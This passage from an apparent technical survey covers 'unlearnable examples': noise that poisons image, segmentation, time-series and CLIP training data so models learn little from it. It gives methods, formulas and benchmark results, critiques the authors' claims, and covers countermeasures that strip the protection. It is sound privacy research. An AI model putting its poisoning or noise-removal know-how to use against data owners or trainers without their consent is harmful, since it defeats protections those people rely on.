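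Yu and colleagues found that sample-wise noise correlates with the label after all. They labeled each noise pattern with the class of its image and trained a linear model on the noise alone. A linear model scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, so it can recognize only simple patterns. It fitted the error-minimizing noise with 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for clean images, so the noise is linearly separable by class. Three other kinds of noise, including error-maximizing noise, were also linearly separable or nearly so. Yu and colleagues concluded that all four kinds work as shortcuts.

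To test whether separability is enough, they made noise without a surrogate model or any photographs. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it, expanded each coordinate into an 8×8 block of pixels, and scaled the result down until it was faint. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy, which is lower than with error-minimizing noise and therefore better for the data's owner. The noise took under three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise.

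Without the blocks, the noise was just as separable, but networks trained with ordinary cropping and flipping still learned the images. Separability alone is therefore not enough, although Yu and colleagues describe it as sufficient. The noise must also survive augmentation, and it probably has to suit the local filters of a convolutional network.

Tests on trained networks show more directly that the networks use the noise. Huang and colleagues added one class's noise to clean test images from other classes. When at least 80% of the training set carried class-wise error-minimizing noise, the network predicted the noise's class about three times in four. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with noise from randomly chosen training images. Networks trained on their linear noise predicted the noise's class 96.36% of the time, and they report relatively high rates for error-minimizing noise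 too. The rate was only 17.97% for Fu and colleagues' robust version, which is designed to withstand adversarial training. That noise may depend on the image it was made for.

### What networks still learn from protected data

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues challenged the shortcut explanation in two ways, first with a counterexample. In autoregressive noise, a fixed rule computes each pixel from its neighbors. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of these patterns, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached just 13.77% accuracy. Noise can therefore work without being linearly separable. But a small two-layer convolutional network can tell these patterns apart, so they are still simple for the kind of network trained on them.

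Their second challenge was that a network with poor accuracy may still have learned useful features. To test for this, after each training epoch they froze every layer except the last, trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, and measured the accuracy. They kept the best result. They used an untrained ResNet-18 as the baseline because even random features are somewhat useful.

| Training data | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
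|---|---|
| None (random network) | 35.97% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 69.99% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 39.56% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 34.09% |

Networks learn useful features from some protected datasets, so an owner who cares about privacy should not rely on low test accuracy alone. But this finding hardly applies to error-minimizing noise, which left a ResNet-18 with features about as good as random ones. The result depends on the network: a vision transformer scored 12 points above its random baseline with sample-wise noise, while GoogLeNet scored 7 points below its own.

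Zhu and colleagues proposed replacing the shortcut explanation with one based on mutual information, which here means how much a network's features for the protected images reveal about its features for the clean ones. Across different kinds of noise, the drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy. For linear separability, the correlation was only 0.03 when they measured the noise alone and 0.28 when they measured the noisy images.

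This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The 0.78 includes random noise, which the other two figures leave out, and it falls to 0.70 over the same nine methods. For seven of the nine, a linear model fits the noise with more than 92% accuracy, so separability varies too little among them to explain much. Lower mutual information may also be a result of the noise working rather than the reason it works. If a network has learned the noise instead of the images, its features for clean and protected images will have less in common.

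Zhu and colleagues' results for simple models are a better argument against a purely linear explanation. A linear classifier trained on images with error-minimizing noise still reached 32.09% accuracy on clean images, not far below the 39.13% it reached with clean training data, while a ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. A purely linear shortcut should hurt a linear classifier badly, so how deeper networks use the noise evidently matters as well.

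The evidence favors a looser version of the shortcut explanation, in which noise works when a network can learn it more easily than the images. Making the noise linearly separable is the most common way to achieve this, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The gradient is then small, as Huang and colleagues had in mind, because a network that has learned the noise has little loss left to reduce.

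If this version is right, the noise should also be weaker against a network that already recognizes objects, and it is. Li and colleagues finetuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise. A ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 84.10% after finetuning on clean images, and a VGG-11 reached 80.90%, compared with 88.39%. The pretrained ResNet-18's parameters moved about as much as they did on clean data, so the gradient had not dropped to near zero. As they replaced more of its pretrained layers with random ones, the noise regained its effect.

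If the trainer also freezes the early layers, much of the noise may not reach the rest of the network. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) attributes this to the layers' training on natural photographs, which makes them respond mainly to smooth, large-scale structure and filter out the finer patterns of the noise.

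## Unlearnable noise for unknown labels, image segmentation and time series

Error-minimizing noise lowers the loss for one set of labels, so the data owner has to guess which labels the trainer will use. Someone who posts pet photos, for example, cannot know whether a company will label the photos by species, by breed or by an object in the background. Ma and collaborators later designed noise for cases where the trainer's labels are unknown, for image segmentation, and for time series.

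### Why noise made for one set of labels fails on another

The noise works best when each pattern predicts a label. Merging classes should weaken it only a little, since cat noise and dog noise would both predict "animal". But if the trainer divides the owner's classes among different labels, images with different labels carry the same noise, and the network has to use what the photographs show to tell them apart.

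In *Unlearnable Clusters*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested whether noise computed without the real labels could make CIFAR-10 images unlearnable. They used a network trained on ImageNet to compute four kinds of noise, including error-minimizing noise, based on the labels it predicted. ResNet-18 models trained on the resulting images with their real labels still learned to classify clean images, whereas noise computed for the real labels had prevented such learning.

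The test changes both the surrogate model and the labels, but the labels are the more likely cause, because noise that Huang and colleagues computed on ImageNet still worked on CIFAR-10 when each class had its own pattern.

### Moving each cluster toward another

Zhang and colleagues replaced classes with clusters, groups of images that a pretrained network represents similarly. The owner first passes all the images through the surrogate and records the features just before its final layer. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the images into ten clusters, each with a center μᵢ. For each cluster, the owner then trains a new noise generator G to minimize

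Σ d( f(x + G(σ; θᵢ)), μᵢ₊₁ ), summed over the images x in cluster i

Here f gives the surrogate's features, σ is a random input, θᵢ are the generator's parameters and d measures distance. The noise therefore moves the whole cluster toward the center of the next one, and the last cluster toward the center of the first. Each generator produces one pattern, which the owner limits to 16/255 and adds to every image in the cluster.

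The owner needs the image collection, a pretrained surrogate and enough computing power to train ten generators, but not labels or knowledge of the trainer's network. The basic version, UC, uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as its surrogate. UC-CLIP uses CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on over 400 million image-text pairs and is therefore less tied to a fixed list of classes.

The tests used six datasets and three kinds of network with random starting weights. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

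| Dataset | Clean training data | Error-minimizing noise | UC | UC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 62.31% | 52.96% | 12.21% | 4.69% |
| Cars | 67.18% | 54.43% | 33.57% | 4.74% |
| Flowers | 67.18% | 50.58% | 35.55% | 10.07% |
| Food | 78.97% | 75.47% | 55.29% | 19.07% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.08% | 38.48% | 20.38% | 3.89% |
| ImageNet subset (100 classes) | 77.76% | 74.20% | 54.80% | 39.78% |

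(The identical clean figures for Cars and Flowers may be a copying error.)

UC-CLIP is clearly the better version, but models trained on the ImageNet subset it protects are still usable. On that subset, UC barely improved on an older method, DeepConfuse, which left accuracy at 55.12%. With a RegNetX network, DeepConfuse protected the data better than UC, leaving accuracy at 49.88% compared with 56.10%.

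Zhang and colleagues also regrouped the 37 Pets breeds into 5 to 36 classes based on how similar their names were. Both versions kept accuracy close to random guessing for every number of classes. The number of clusters mattered little as long as there were at least ten.

### What the network learns from clustered noise

A ResNet-18 trained on Pets with UC noise classified over 60% of test images correctly when they carried the noise too, about as many as a clean model gets right on clean images. The noise therefore cannot be a simple shortcut here. There are ten patterns for 37 breeds, so a pattern narrows the choice to about four breeds on average, and a network that relied on it alone would be right roughly 27% of the time. The network evidently learned to tell breeds apart, but only when the noise is present.

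The protection therefore depends on keeping the patterns secret. As with class-wise noise, a trainer who had one original image from each cluster could subtract the noise from nearly the whole dataset.

### Commercial platforms and countermeasures

Zhang and colleagues uploaded protected versions of the Cars dataset to two commercial training services, Microsoft Azure and Baidu PaddlePaddle, without knowing which networks or settings the services used. For this test they added a version of UC-CLIP that used a vision transformer as the surrogate.

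| Training data | Azure | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.45% | 83.74% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 44.06% | 44.40% |
| UC | 36.40% | 30.96% |
| UC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 26.97% | 25.79% |
| UC-CLIP, vision transformer | 22.47% | 11.49% |

The strongest version worked well on PaddlePaddle, but models trained on Azure still kept almost half of the original accuracy. All these runs used the platforms' fastest training option, so longer training might give different results.

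They tested four countermeasures on Pets. Gaussian smoothing, which blurs the images slightly, was the most effective, raising accuracy to 24.26% for UC and 18.59% for UC-CLIP. Mixup, CutMix and Cutout left it at 14.50% or lower. The tests were fairly mild because they didn't include adversarial training, which recovers most of the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10.

An independent test found weaker protection. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, measured 24.07% accuracy on Pets with UC-CLIP, compared with 49.56% on clean data. On Cars, the figures were 10.93% and 43.25%. They then trained a generative model on pairs of original and protected images to reverse the noise. With at most 1,000 pairs, the model restored accuracy to the level of unprotected data. A trainer could get these pairs by running a few unprotected photographs through a public protection service.

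Later methods are designed to avoid computing new noise for each dataset. In *One for All*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a single noise generator for new datasets and labels. When Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with random starting weights still reached 41.34% accuracy, and one pretrained on ImageNet reached 65.70%. They did not test *Unlearnable Clusters*, so its resistance to pretrained networks remains uncertain. *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (2025) also concludes that most existing noise is closely tied to its training set and loses much of its effect on new data or tasks.

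### UnSeg: one generator for segmentation

A segmentation model labels pixels instead of whole images. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, instance segmentation outlines each object separately, and panoptic segmentation does both. An owner is even less likely to know the labels for segmentation, because a single street photograph may contain dozens of objects.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *UnSeg*, built a generator that adds noise to any object the owner selects. Ye Sun, Ma and Jiang were at Fudan, with coauthors at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tongji University. They started from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object when a user marks it with a point, a box or a rough mask. They froze SAM's parameters and added three trainable vectors, called noise tokens. The noise is

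δ = ε · tanh(F·T)

where F holds SAM's features for each pixel, T holds the noise tokens and ε is the perturbation budget. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the noise never exceeds ε. The budget is 8/255 on the selected object and 2/255 elsewhere.

Training uses the same min-min objective as error-minimizing noise, but with one generator instead of separate noise for each image. The surrogate has SAM's architecture but does not start from SAM's trained parameters. It trains for one epoch to segment images with the noise added, then stays fixed for three epochs while the generator learns to lower the same segmentation loss further. The two alternate for 27 epochs on 44,320 images with precise object masks, which took about ten hours on eight consumer graphics cards.

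At first, the noise lowered the loss so quickly that the surrogate had little left to learn. Sun and colleagues divided ε by a whole number during training and restored its full value when protecting images. They also relabeled the background as part of the object while training the generator. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the smaller ε reduced a segmentation model's score from 19 to 7.2, and relabeling reduced it further to 6.2. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the smaller ε alone made protection slightly worse, and only the combination helped.

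Once the generator is trained, an owner needs only the image and a mask of each object to protect. The generator makes the noise in a single pass, and the owner doesn't need to know the task, labels or network of anyone who later trains a model on the image.

### How far segmentation scores fall

Sun and colleagues tested UnSeg on six segmentation tasks and ten datasets, and on object detection. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. PQ is the usual score for panoptic segmentation, and AP is the usual score for finding single objects.

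| Task and dataset | Model | Score | Clean training data | UnSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, Pascal VOC | DeepLabV1 | mIoU | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Semantic, ADE20K | Mask2Former | mIoU | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Semantic, Cityscapes | Mask2Former | mIoU | 79.4 | 10.9 |
| Panoptic, Cityscapes | Mask2Former | PQ | 62.1 | 5.7 |
| Panoptic, COCO | Mask2Former | PQ | 51.9 | 4.2 |
| Instance, COCO | Mask2Former | AP | 43.7 | 4.0 |
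| Object detection, COCO | DINO | AP | 48.7 | 6.1 |

The Mask2Former models here use a ResNet-50 to extract features. UnSeg protected large objects better than small ones. In object detection, the score for large objects fell from 62.9 to 2.4, while the score for small ones fell from 31.1 to 9.3. On chest X-rays, a noise budget of 4/255 reduced the score for lung segmentation to zero.

CUDA, which blurs each class with its own filter, did slightly better than UnSeg on ADE20K, leaving a PQ of 10.7 compared with UnSeg's 11.7. But UnSeg was much more consistent, as CUDA left a PQ of 51.6 on Cityscapes.

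These results come from protecting every labeled class. Protecting only chosen objects, which is UnSeg's distinguishing feature, worked less well. When Sun and colleagues protected only five Pascal VOC classes, the results varied widely.

| Protected class | Clean training data | UnSeg | UnSeg with a randomly initialized generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 80.9 | 30.5 | 28.1 |
| Bicycle | 35.6 | 16.4 | 6.2 |
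| Bird | 84.4 | 58.6 | 42.1 |
| Boat | 65.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| Bottle | 74.7 | 40.4 | 25.9 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that birds and bottles are harder to protect because their shapes and textures are simple. In the last column, a generator that started from random parameters did better on all five classes, which casts doubt on another of their explanations, that UnSeg transfers well because SAM has already learned from 11 million images. SAM may help mainly by letting users select objects.

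The choice of surrogate matters more. The surrogate's image encoder starts from a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, although the paper's abstract describes the surrogate as trained from scratch. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels instead, UnSeg reduced PQ on Cityscapes only to 42.5, rather than to 5.7. Sun and colleagues think the ResNet-50 biases the noise toward particular categories.

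### JPEG compression and partly protected data

Sun and colleagues tested four countermeasures with DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC.

| Countermeasure | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Gaussian filter | 7.3 |
| Adversarial training | 23.1 |
| Adversarial training designed for segmentation | 28.5 |
| JPEG compression | 44.8 |
| Clean data, no countermeasure | 75.1 |

They stress that JPEG compression still leaves the score 30.3 points below the clean one, but compression takes little compute and recovers more than half of the score. The comparison also lacks a control that applies compression and adversarial training to clean data. These countermeasures may lower the score there too, so some of the remaining gap may come from them instead of the noise.

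As with error-minimizing noise, a trainer can still get a good model when only part of the data is protected. With 20% of Pascal VOC left clean, DeepLabV3 reached an mIoU of 72.4, compared with 76.2 when all of it was clean. Adding the protected images to the clean ones raised the mIoU by less than a point.

Medical scans may need different noise. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists UnSeg alongside UMed, which alters the contours and textures in medical images. In *VoxShield*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapted several methods designed for flat images to three-dimensional scans, but did not test UnSeg. Error-minimizing noise lowered the overlap score for brain tumors only from 80.0 to 69.3, while UMed lowered it to 40.2. Networks for such scans combine neighboring slices, which partly smooths out noise computed for each slice separately. VoxShield varies the noise's mix of fine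 and coarse patterns as much as possible between adjacent slices, and it reduced the score to almost zero.

*Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) reports that existing methods can still fail when trainers use images for different vision tasks, and proposes another generator to address this. UnSeg's result on object detection is encouraging, but detection is closely related to segmentation, and the test used the same COCO photographs.

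### Protecting part of a time series

A time series, such as a recording of a heartbeat or speech, is a sequence of values ordered in time. Recurrent networks read it one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps, so noise at one step can affect everything they compute afterward. An owner may want to protect only part of a recording, such as one person's words in a conversation.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series*, therefore added a control vector v, which is 1 at the moments to protect and 0 elsewhere. Their method alternately adjusts the surrogate f and the noise δ to minimize the average of

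| ℓ(f(x + δ⊙v), y) − α·ℓ(f(x⊙(1 − v)), y) |

Here ⊙ means the sequences are multiplied at each time step, and α is 1 in the tests. The first loss is for the recording with noise in the protected segment, and the second is for the recording with that segment erased. Making the two losses equal should keep the network from learning more than it would if the segment were missing.

If the owner protects the whole recording, the second loss is computed on a blank sequence, whose class the network can only guess. The objective then keeps the loss near the level of guessing, so it differs slightly from error minimization, which pushes the loss toward zero.

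The data owner in this scenario knows more than the owner in UnSeg, including the general character of the dataset and the kind of network the trainer will use. The owner also needs labels and must train a surrogate model, here a recurrent network with three hidden layers. The noise can be up to 5% of each recording's largest value.

Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy was 84.34% with clean training data. It fell to 12.16% when noise covered 20% of each recording, 7.66% when it covered half, and 4.61% when it covered the whole recording. Erasing half of each recording left an accuracy of 70.16%, and accuracy should have stayed near that level if the noise affected only the protected segments. The noise seems to spoil the rest of the recording too, which was meant to stay usable.

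Some of the accuracies are also suspiciously low. On Earthquakes, a dataset with two classes, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 3.1% with full coverage. A trainer could swap the model's two answers and get 96.9% accuracy, far higher than the clean model's.

Jiang and colleagues also trained generative models on one class of each dataset, with noise in half of that class's samples. Classifiers trained on the generated data scored 2.6% to 13.6% on real recordings, compared with 49.0% to 88.0% when the generative models learned from clean data. This would be much stronger protection than an image dataset gets from noise on half of its images. They tested no countermeasures, not even smoothing the recordings, so it is unknown how easily a trainer could remove the noise.

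## Unlearnable examples for contrastive and vision-language pretraining

Nearly all the noise described so far targets models that learn to predict labels. Many large models are first trained with contrastive learning, which uses no class labels, and noise that ruins a classifier often has little effect on this training.

### Why noise tied to labels has little effect

SimCLR, a standard contrastive method for images, makes two random versions of each image by cropping it and changing its colors. It trains an encoder to give the two versions (called views) similar features and to give different images different features. CLIP does the same with images and captions. For a batch of pairs, its loss for matching image i to its caption is

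Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(⟨vᵢ, tᵢ⟩/τ) / Σⱼ exp(⟨vᵢ, tⱼ⟩/τ) ]

where vᵢ and tⱼ are the features of image i and caption j, the inner product ⟨ ⟩ measures their similarity, and τ is a number that the model also learns. This is the InfoNCE loss. As *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) explains, CLIP adds the same loss in the other direction, from captions to images.

Error-minimizing noise gives images of the same class similar patterns. A classifier can predict the label from such a pattern, but the contrastive loss doesn't use labels, and a pattern shared by all cats doesn't help distinguish one cat picture from another. A shortcut for contrastive learning has to survive random cropping and color changes and still make two views of an image match, or make an image match its own caption. The color changes alone may weaken error-minimizing noise, since training classifiers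 on grayscale images removed most of its effect.

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, found that error-minimizing noise cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.79% to 14.74%. When they instead trained an encoder with SimCLR on the same images and then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen features, accuracy was 89.79%, compared with 90.04% for clean images. The adversarial noise from Fowl and colleagues was somewhat more effective against SimCLR, lowering its accuracy from 91.8% to 81.5% in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022). A trainer can therefore get around most label-based noise by not using the labels until the last step.

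### Contrastive poisoning

He and colleagues, at MIT, compute their noise with the contrastive loss itself. They solve

min over θ and δ of the average of L_CL(f_θ; {xᵢ + δ(xᵢ)}), with every pixel change at most 8/255

where f_θ is the encoder, δ(xᵢ) is the noise on image xᵢ, and the loss compares all the images in a batch. As with error-minimizing noise, the algorithm alternates between updating the network and updating the noise. In the sample-wise version, each image's noise follows its own gradient. In the class-wise version, the algorithm adds up the gradients of all images in a class and updates one shared pattern, so the owner needs labels.

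The noise must also work after the random changes to each view, so He and colleagues compute gradients through those changes back to the original pixels. Two other contrastive methods, MoCo and BYOL, compare one view's features with those from a second encoder, a slowly moving average of the first. Normal training sends no gradient through the second encoder, but He and colleagues include that gradient when they compute the noise. Against MoCo, this extra gradient lowered accuracy with sample-wise noise from 74.8% to 55.1%.

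The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier on frozen features.

| Noise | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Random | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Sample-wise, computed with the method in the column | 44.9% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| Sample-wise, computed with SimCLR | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Class-wise, computed with BYOL | 60.7% | 61.8% | 56.9% |

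Sample-wise noise computed with SimCLR did little against MoCo and BYOL. Sample-wise noise computed with MoCo transferred better, reducing accuracy to 54.9% with SimCLR and 71.1% with BYOL. Class-wise noise never reduced SimCLR's accuracy below 60.7%, but it worked about equally well against all three methods. It also reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to about 10%, because they could learn to predict the label from the noise pattern shared by each class.

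The damage also carries over to other data. An encoder trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images with sample-wise noise reached only 43.1% accuracy on STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, even though the final classifier was trained on clean STL-10 images. An encoder trained without the noise reached 78.2%.

He and colleagues found that the noise they computed with SimCLR is not linearly separable by class. It makes two views of the same image too easy to match. The distance between the features of the two views was always close to zero for poisoned images, but could be as large as one for clean images. The encoder had learned to match the noise rather than to recognize an object after cropping or recoloring.

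Partial protection works differently here than with error-minimizing noise, where protected images mostly added nothing. He and colleagues compared training on mixtures of protected and clean images with training on the clean images alone.

| Share protected | Clean images only | Clean and sample-wise | Clean and class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
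| 80% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% |

When most of the data carries sample-wise noise, the protected images do harm, and a trainer who could identify them would do better to discard them. They make no real difference when only 20% of the data is protected. Images with class-wise noise still help the trainer, whatever their share of the data. Adding faint random noise to the images also weakened the class-wise protection, raising accuracy from about 68% to 90.3%. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) reports that purification with a diffusion model recovers data protected against either kind of training.

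### Transferable Unlearnable Examples

Sample-wise contrastive noise has the opposite weakness to error-minimizing noise, since a trainer can get around it by using the labels. Ren and colleagues, mostly at Michigan State University but with Ma at Fudan, designed one noise for both cases. Their method, TUE, adds a term that pulls together the noise patterns within each class and pushes different classes apart:

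L_S = average over pairs of classes i and j of (σᵢ + σⱼ) / d_ij

Here σᵢ is the average distance of class i's noise patterns from their center, and d_ij is the distance between the centers of classes i and j. If two classes have a σ of 1 each and their centers are 4 apart, the term is 0.5. Moving the centers 8 apart halves it. A low value means that even a linear classifier can tell the classes' noise apart. The noise then minimizes

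L_CL(two views of x + δ) + λ·L_S

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The encoder trains on the contrastive loss alone.

The noise in the last two rows of the table comes from the same contrastive method that the trainer uses. "Supervised" means ordinary training with labels.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% | 89.90% | 90.59% |
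| Error-minimizing | 14.74% | 89.79% | 89.18% | 91.43% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 92.62–93.50% | 47.78% | 44.24% | 30.43% |
| TUE | 10.03–10.67% | 52.38% | 63.38% | 35.57% |

TUE stops supervised learning completely, but loses about 5 points of protection against SimCLR and SimSiam and 19 against MoCo. Of the methods in Ren and colleagues' table, only TUE works against both supervised and contrastive learning. They call it the only method that does, but the contrastive poisoning in their table behaves like the sample-wise version. He and colleagues' class-wise version had already worked against both, though less well against SimCLR. The tests also assume that the owner knows which contrastive method the trainer will use, which mattered a great deal for the sample-wise noise that He and colleagues computed with SimCLR.

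Clear separation between classes makes the noise less dependent on particular images. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the patterns among images of the same class, supervised accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74% with error-minimizing noise but stayed at about 10% with TUE. TUE noise computed on CIFAR-10 also protected a dataset of house-number images, keeping accuracy between 9.77% and 11.29%, compared with 27.59% for error-minimizing noise. For a dataset with more classes or images, the owner can make extra patterns by averaging existing ones.

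### Adding words to captions

CLIP makes the owner's task harder because every image may have a different caption. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* that this leaves the shortcuts too dispersed for the model to learn easily, since the noise on each image has to point toward a different text. In classification, the noise on thousands of images points toward one label, so the network soon learns the connection.

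Their method, multi-step error minimization (MEM), gives the model an easier text to match. It adds a few words, the text trigger, to the start of each caption and optimizes them together with the image noise:

min over δ and t of the average of [ min over f of L(f(I + δ, T ⊕ t)) ]

Here, I is the image, T is the caption, t is the trigger, ⊕ adds the trigger to the caption, and L is the CLIP loss. When updating the noise, MEM shuffles the captions among the images in a batch but keeps each image's own trigger, so that the noise becomes tied to the trigger instead of the caption. When updating the trigger, it uses the gradient with respect to the current word to estimate how much each possible replacement would lower the loss, then tests the best candidates. It stops when the loss falls below 0.01.

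Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch and tested how well they matched images to captions. The table gives Hit@10, the percentage of correct captions that appear among the ten captions most similar to the image.

| Noise | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 46.5 | 65.1 |
| Error-maximizing | 12.9 | 36.7 | 63.8 |
| Error-minimizing | 13.8 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| MEM, three-word trigger | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
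| MEM, five-word trigger | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Random guessing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

MEM was the most consistent method, but on COCO, the largest dataset, plain error-minimizing noise worked almost as well. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because captions lie closer together in a larger dataset. If so, the trigger would help data owners less as their datasets grow.

The triggers are also easy to notice. One caption about a girl in a pink shirt begins with "And lopez". Choosing the words with a language model gave "Next, suddenly", which reads better but protected less. A trainer who deletes or rewrites the opening words would lose little. In a later test of MEM's image noise with unaltered captions, Hit@10 on Flickr30k was 47.6, versus 49.3 for clean data.

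MEM's most realistic test starts from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models. Liu and colleagues gave new names to 200 celebrities CLIP could already recognize, then finetuned the models on their photographs. With clean data, a ResNet-50 model had a Hit@10 of 80.7 and a vision transformer 94. With MEM's noise and three-word triggers, the scores were 6.7 and 93.3. The noise, computed with a pretrained ResNet-50, also worked on a ResNet-101, but the transformer learned the new names almost as well as it did from clean data. The noise was more effective against transformers trained from scratch, so pretraining probably plays a part.

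### T2UE: making noise from a description

All these methods compute an image's noise from the image itself. Most people lack the hardware for this, so they would have to upload their private photographs to a service to protect them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *T2UE*, avoid this by generating the noise from a text description. The owner sends only the description to the service, receives a noise pattern and adds it to the photograph at home. Hanxun Huang is at Melbourne, and the other five authors, including Ma and Jiang, are at Fudan.

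The generator is an adapted version of SSA-GAN, a network that normally makes pictures from text. It takes two inputs, the description's features e from CLIP's frozen text encoder and a random vector z. A series of blocks turns z into a full-size pattern, and the text controls each block through its normalization step:

h′ = γ(e)·(h − μ)/s + β(e)

Here h is a channel's activations, μ and s are their mean and standard deviation, and small networks compute the scale γ and the shift β from the text description. The description therefore controls how strongly each channel contributes to the pattern. The final pattern changes each pixel by at most 8/255. Ma and colleagues chose this generator over a large diffusion model because it needs less memory and training time.

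They trained it on COCO's images and captions, with a pretrained CLIP model as a fixed surrogate, to minimize

average of L_InfoNCE(f_I(I + G(e, z)), f_T(T))

where G is the generator and f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. The generator never sees the image I, so it has to make a pattern that pulls any image's features toward the description. A model that later trains on the protected pairs can match the pattern to the caption and ignore the photograph.

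### What T2UE does to retrieval

Ma and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on protected data, using a ResNet-50 image encoder. They ran MEM without its text triggers because they assumed that users would not change their captions. The table gives Hit@10 for finding the caption of an image.

| Noise | Needs the image | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | Tiny-MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.7 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
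| Error-minimizing | Yes | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial (Fowl and colleagues) | Yes | 14.3 | 39.7 | 7.4 |
| MEM, three-word version, no triggers | Yes | 15.9 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| T2UE | No | 11.6 | 18.2 | 7.4 |

T2UE gives substantial protection considering that it doesn't use the image, but the older error-minimizing noise is clearly stronger. The T2UE paper's claim to outperform existing multimodal methods depends on removing MEM's triggers. In MEM's own paper, MEM with triggers reduced Hit@10 to about 4 on both Flickr datasets.

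Ma and colleagues also replaced the captions with varied ones from an image captioning model and concluded that T2UE is robust to such changes. The results are weaker than this conclusion suggests. On Flickr8k, Hit@10 was 5.6 with T2UE and 5.4 without it. On Flickr30k, T2UE lowered Hit@10 from 8.1 to 3.0, but the new captions alone had already lowered the clean model's score from 49.3 to 8.1, so the model learned little from the data even without T2UE.

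### Classifiers and partly protected data

For classifiers, the owner can use a fixed text template and one z to make one pattern per class, or vary both to make a different one for each image. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 10.02% accuracy with class-wise noise and 13.76% with sample-wise noise, compared with 90.34% without noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 65.98% to 1.08% and 1.82%, respectively. The sample-wise results are more informative because even random class-wise noise works on classifiers. Sample-wise noise was less effective on a VGG-11, which reached 28.43% on CIFAR-10.

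Accuracy dropped sharply when only part of CIFAR-10 carried class-wise noise, to 79.46% with 20% of the images protected and 68.44% with 80% protected. In Huang and colleagues' tests, leaving out a fifth of the images lowered accuracy by only about one point. But Ma and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the clean images alone, and their paper lists the model for this test as ResNet-18 in one place and ResNet-50 in another, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the noise.

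### Costs and remaining exposure

Once the generator is trained, it produces noise quickly. These are the hours each method needs to protect each dataset, where the other methods use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Method | Flickr8k | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial, including training its surrogate | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| MEM, three-word trigger | 4.4 | 36.2 |
| T2UE | 0.3 | 1.8 |

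The T2UE figures don't include training the generator, which took 300 or 500 passes through COCO, depending on the version. If many people share the generator, this matters little because it needs training only once.

Sharing the generator creates another risk, however. The owner publishes the caption unchanged, so a trainer who obtains the generator knows everything used to make the noise except z. The trainer could generate noise for any caption and train a model to remove it. Ma and colleagues did not test such an attack, though they tested three kinds of augmentation, none of which restored accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Ma co-wrote, classes both T2UE and MEM as "Non-Adaptive" but describes TUE as resistant to changes in the training procedure.

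Two generators for image classification, *One for All* and VTG, are also guided by descriptions. *MUGEN* (2026), which makes unlearnable graphs, points out that both need descriptions of concepts or classes during optimization and have been tested mostly in vision.

### How far the tests are from web-scale training

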